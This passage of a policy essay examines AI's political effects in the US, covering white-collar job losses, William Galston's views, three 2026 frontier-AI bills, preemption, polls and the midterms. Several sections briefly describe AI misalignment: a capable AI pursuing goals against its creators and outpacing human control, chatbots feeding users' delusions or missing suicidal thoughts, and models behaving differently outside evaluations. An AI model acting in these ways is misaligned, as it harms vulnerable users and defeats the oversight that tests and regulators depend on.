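Education could make a revolt by office workers louder. In the Financial Times' *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University argues that factory workers lost their jobs and then became invisible because they lacked professional networks and didn't know how to use the media, while laid-off lawyers and programmers have both the networks and the media skills. Chakravorti expects their rage to drive the backlash against AI, but on Galston's theory, being heard could also weaken that backlash. If resentment grows out of silence, politicians who hear complaints early have a chance to answer them before the resentment hardens. Graduates also already vote at higher rates than other Americans, so losing a job is more likely to change the minds of existing voters than to bring out new ones.

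Savings may delay the political reaction, because a professional with money in the bank can wait longer for a comparable job than a factory worker could, though professionals often have larger mortgages too. According to CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, roughly 20 million Americans work in the office, administrative and business occupations most exposed to AI, and long unemployment would damage many families' balance sheets as well as their incomes. Educated people without prospects have helped to bring down governments before. Jobless graduates drove the Arab Spring, according to an article in The Royal Gazette, but modern Western countries have much deeper defences against disorder.

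A recent survey supports the part of Galston's theory that concerns respect. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India why they value their jobs. Only 26 percent valued them mainly for the pay. The others cared most about the work itself, the company of colleagues or their standing. The proportions were much the same among white-collar and blue-collar workers, so office workers don't appear to be less attached to their work. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those with motives other than pay showed the steepest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. The survey recorded attitudes at one moment, so it can't show that fear of AI caused the pessimism, and the pessimism may not affect how people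 vote.

Anger about AI has arrived before mass layoffs. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes a backlash in both parties' 2026 campaigns over data centres and surveillance cameras rather than job losses.

### Wealth, retraining and the dole

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, share Galston's concern about discontent but also warn about concentrated wealth. If the gains from AI go to a few people while human labour loses value, the rich gain more influence over government. The weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality, which weakens it further. This could happen even if displaced workers never revolted. Galston's mechanism depends on voters influencing politics, whereas Bell and Korinek fear that ordinary voters will lose influence.

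They propose to use research funding to favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, strengthen unions, and stop the tax system from favouring machines over employees. They would also enforce competition law and limit the influence of money on politics.

Gramm and Solon (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, think that government help would make matters worse. Their main example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962 and gave training and income support to more than five million people harmed by foreign trade. They cite government studies that found the programme did not raise earnings and that comparable workers outside it found jobs faster. They also cite a 1988 study that found each extra week of unemployment benefit kept people out of work for up to one more day.

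The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance gives strong reason to doubt that retraining will prevent a revolt. The comparison may exaggerate the failure, however, since people who expected to find work quickly had less reason to enrol. The 1988 result also implies a fairly small effect, with ten more weeks of benefit leading to at most ten more days without a job. Gramm and Solon propose a mandatory work requirement and a national AI system that would assess unemployed people, train them individually and match them with vacancies. Bell and Korinek warn against work requirements if AI makes jobs scarce. The disagreement depends largely on whether there will be enough vacancies.

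Other Brookings writers have looked for intermediate options. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers against disruption by AI. Brookings also lists among current proposals more generous unemployment insurance that would replace more of a white-collar salary. Such schemes would help workers pay their bills, but it is less clear that they would reduce political discontent. Jacobs cites research in which welfare payments failed to stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populism. In his own survey, most people said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120 percent of it.

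## What does Galston think government should do about AI, and what does the public want?

In August 2025 Galston argued that government should take AI's dangers seriously without giving in to fears of human extinction. He wanted officials, companies and technical experts to work out the balance together. His position was very general, and by December 2026 members of Congress had made three far more specific proposals. Polls suggest that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but the issue seems to have decided few races in the November 2026 midterms.

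### Between complacency and panic

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Galston (2025), in *AI Doomsayer*, discussed this risk through the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky mainly fears misalignment, which means that a very capable AI could develop goals that conflict with its creators' goals. If the AI could also improve itself faster than people could control it, humanity might get only one chance to build it safely. Yudkowsky therefore wants officials to slow AI down and regulate it.

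Galston found this alarm excessive. He complained that Yudkowsky wrote as though nobody else had considered the problem, when Google researchers had just published a long assessment of it with proposed defences. He also pointed out that experts disagree. The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI could reach superhuman intelligence by 2030 and explored scenarios in which it might exterminate people, but Princeton computer scientists had argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would stay manageable for the foreseeable future. Galston thought it unclear whether human-level AI was within reach, or whether progress was speeding up.

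Galston's doubt about the pace of progress looks weaker now, because AI models have improved very quickly since he wrote. That leaves less time to find out whether Yudkowsky is right about misalignment, though it doesn't prove that he is. Google's assessment is also weaker support than Galston suggests, since a company that plans defences against misalignment must think it possible. Disagreement among experts is a poor reason for calm when one side is predicting extinction. An official who thought the pessimists had even a small chance of being right would still want some precautions, and would have to consider their drawbacks.

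Besides the threat to office jobs, Galston described chatbots that fail to recognise suicidal thoughts in people who use them as therapists, and others that feed a needy user's grandiosity in a "delusional spiral". He attributed these chatbot harms to AI being too closely aligned with what the user wants. But he had defined misalignment as a conflict with the creators' goals. By that definition, a chatbot that flatters users is misaligned if the company set out to build a helpful assistant, so these harms may be small cases of the problem that worries Yudkowsky.

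Galston ended with a call to walk "the narrow path between complacency and panic". The phrase fits his belief that leaders should calm fear, but it gives little guidance on policy, including on who should make the final decision when companies and officials disagree.

### Warnings, a refusal and an accord

A year later, in September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to TheWrap. Leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump refused. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

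That month Galston joined his Brookings colleagues Darrell West and Tom Wheeler on the institution's podcast, *TechTank*. The episode, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026), covered current safety proposals and their effects on competition. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, wrote repeatedly about AI regulation in 2026. He emphasized who controls the rules more than Galston did in his 2025 column.

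In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler criticised the Trump administration's plan for focusing on outcomes while ignoring who controls them. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote, and he wanted institutions answerable to the public to set the rules. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) made the same objection to Trump's voluntary accord with the companies, arguing that it left them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

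Galston's own voluntary scheme, the rapid-response team he proposed for deepfakes in 2020, would have addressed much of Wheeler's complaint. Outsiders would have made the judgements, and platforms that did nothing would have risked losing their legal immunity. Companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises when they could otherwise face a law. Trump's opposition to regulation weakened that threat, at least until the new Congress.

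In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), Wheeler counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. He called legislating in the middle of a technological change important, because companies act in their own interest without rules, but also risky, because lawmakers tend to imagine the future in terms of what they already know and may write rules that don't suit what comes next. Galston's doubts in August 2025 about rapid progress show how quickly such assumptions can become outdated.

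### Three bills in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared the three main proposals. All concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities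 grow. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

In his 2025 column, Galston wanted officials involved, which is compatible with a federal regulator, but he did not say where he would put one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare the government to programmers who keep patching bad code. For decades it has stretched laws written for other industries to cover technology companies, and it has never properly regulated the markets for data, cloud computing and search on which AI depends. A regulator for frontier models alone would leave those markets as they are.

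The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act come closest to the cooperation Galston described, although cooperation would be mandatory for the companies. The limits on capability growth are furthest from his column, because they resemble the slowdown Yudkowsky wanted. Galston might judge them differently after the warnings of 2026.

His essay on deepfakes is a better guide on whether AI should need approval before release, though it concerns another problem. In it he leaned towards making careless platforms liable, which suits a cautious reformer because nobody has to predict which product will do harm. But he also saw that damages could not make up for a corrupted election. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a catastrophe, which could ruin the company responsible long before it had paid its victims. Galston's argument therefore gives anyone who takes that risk seriously a reason to want checks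 before release.

### Washington and the states

Politicians have been as divided over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, as over the choice of regulator. All three bills would set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in place. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) similarly recommends strong federal standards that preserve state authority.

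In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, complained that the Trump administration first proposed to penalise states with AI safety rules while offering no federal substitute. It then suggested a federal vetting scheme to keep unsafe models off the market, he wrote, but quickly backtracked. He was writing in May, just after the administration had delayed an order on government scrutiny of models.

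Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty sets of rules, and a single federal standard would be simpler. But preemption alone would remove state rules without replacing them. In campaign advertising, that would widen the gaps between state laws that already leave many AI-made ads unlabeled. A federal minimum would close those gaps.

Some observers think the country has more AI oversight than its statutes suggest. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) describes "off the books" regulation, in which the major companies keep national security officials informed about their progress. Older liability laws and a few state laws also apply. Informal contact is quick and lets officials see things that companies would never publish, but voters can't inspect it and a president can change it overnight. Galston values constitutional limits on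 power, so he has reason to want something firmer.

### The case against regulation

A regulator that approves models needs a way to tell dangerous ones from safe ones. For ordinary products, it can count injuries. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes for estimating how likely a new model is to cause one, so evaluators test what the model can do and infer the danger from that. But the model might behave differently outside the test, or a user might find an ability that the evaluators missed. A regulator that relies on weak evidence may keep useful products from people or falsely reassure them that a model is safe.

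In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin adds that AI rules are unusually hard to enforce. Governments have long controlled technologies with both civilian and military uses, but he argues that compliance is harder to verify with AI. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and weigh uranium, while a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. Koonin also expects countries to comply with international rules only as far as their interests allow, and he thinks AI's benefits will erode political support for restraint.

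These are good reasons to doubt a permanent international halt. They count less against the milder parts of the bills, and Koonin himself favours shaping AI's development, strengthening society's resilience, and requiring some transparency and accountability from whoever leads the field. Placing evaluators inside companies would make domestic verification easier but would not help with laboratories abroad. His criticism applies most strongly to approval before release, because officials would have to approve or reject systems whose risk they may not be able to measure.

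The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about lost innovation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) thinks the new members want "heavy-handed" rules and hopes the threat of a presidential veto will push them towards lighter ones. Galston is also concerned about innovation. But lighter rules help only if they deal with the danger in question, and Cato makes a stronger case about the harm from regulation than about the harm from a disaster.

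### What the polls ask

The public sounds less patient than either Galston or Cato. In 2026, 64 percent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast, and 57 percent in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll said it was bad for society. The two questions measure different things, since a person can welcome AI and still want it to arrive more slowly. Someone else may think AI is harmful but trust the government even less than the companies.

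Neither question requires people to choose a policy. The phrase "too fast" doesn't mention any drawback of slowing down, such as a delayed medical treatment or a Chinese lead. Support for delay would probably be lower if the question mentioned those drawbacks, and higher if it mentioned extinction. Asking about "regulation" in general also lets each respondent imagine a favourite version of it. One person may be thinking of chatbots for children and another of power bills near a data centre, and a majority made up of both may split over specific legislation.

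Small changes in definition matter even when a survey asks about behaviour. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. A headline could accurately call AI use at work either common or a minority habit. Using AI also doesn't imply approving of it. Brookings introduced a later podcast episode by noting that more Americans are using AI while reporting less trust in it.

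### The midterms as a test

Galston's point about intense minorities helps explain why broad agreement on an issue doesn't necessarily decide votes. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then choose a candidate based on prices, immigration or party loyalty. If both candidates promise to protect children from chatbots, the voter can't choose between them on that issue.

The November 2026 midterms fit this account fairly well. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates in both parties had campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), which lists job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres. These are mostly concrete, local complaints rather than fears of human extinction. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November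 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Galston and his old co-author Kamarck examined the midterm results in *How Democrats won big, and why 2028 remains an open question* (2026). As the title suggests, they did not assume that a big midterm victory would carry over to the next presidential election. The same caution applies to reading the result as a mandate for AI regulation.

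An issue can still shape policy without deciding an election. Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety did well, and said strong legislation had become much more likely. Some of that success may reflect which candidates the groups backed in a Democratic year. Even so, members of Congress who believe industry spending can no longer hurt them are freer to vote for a bill. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which in practice means winning over many Republicans.
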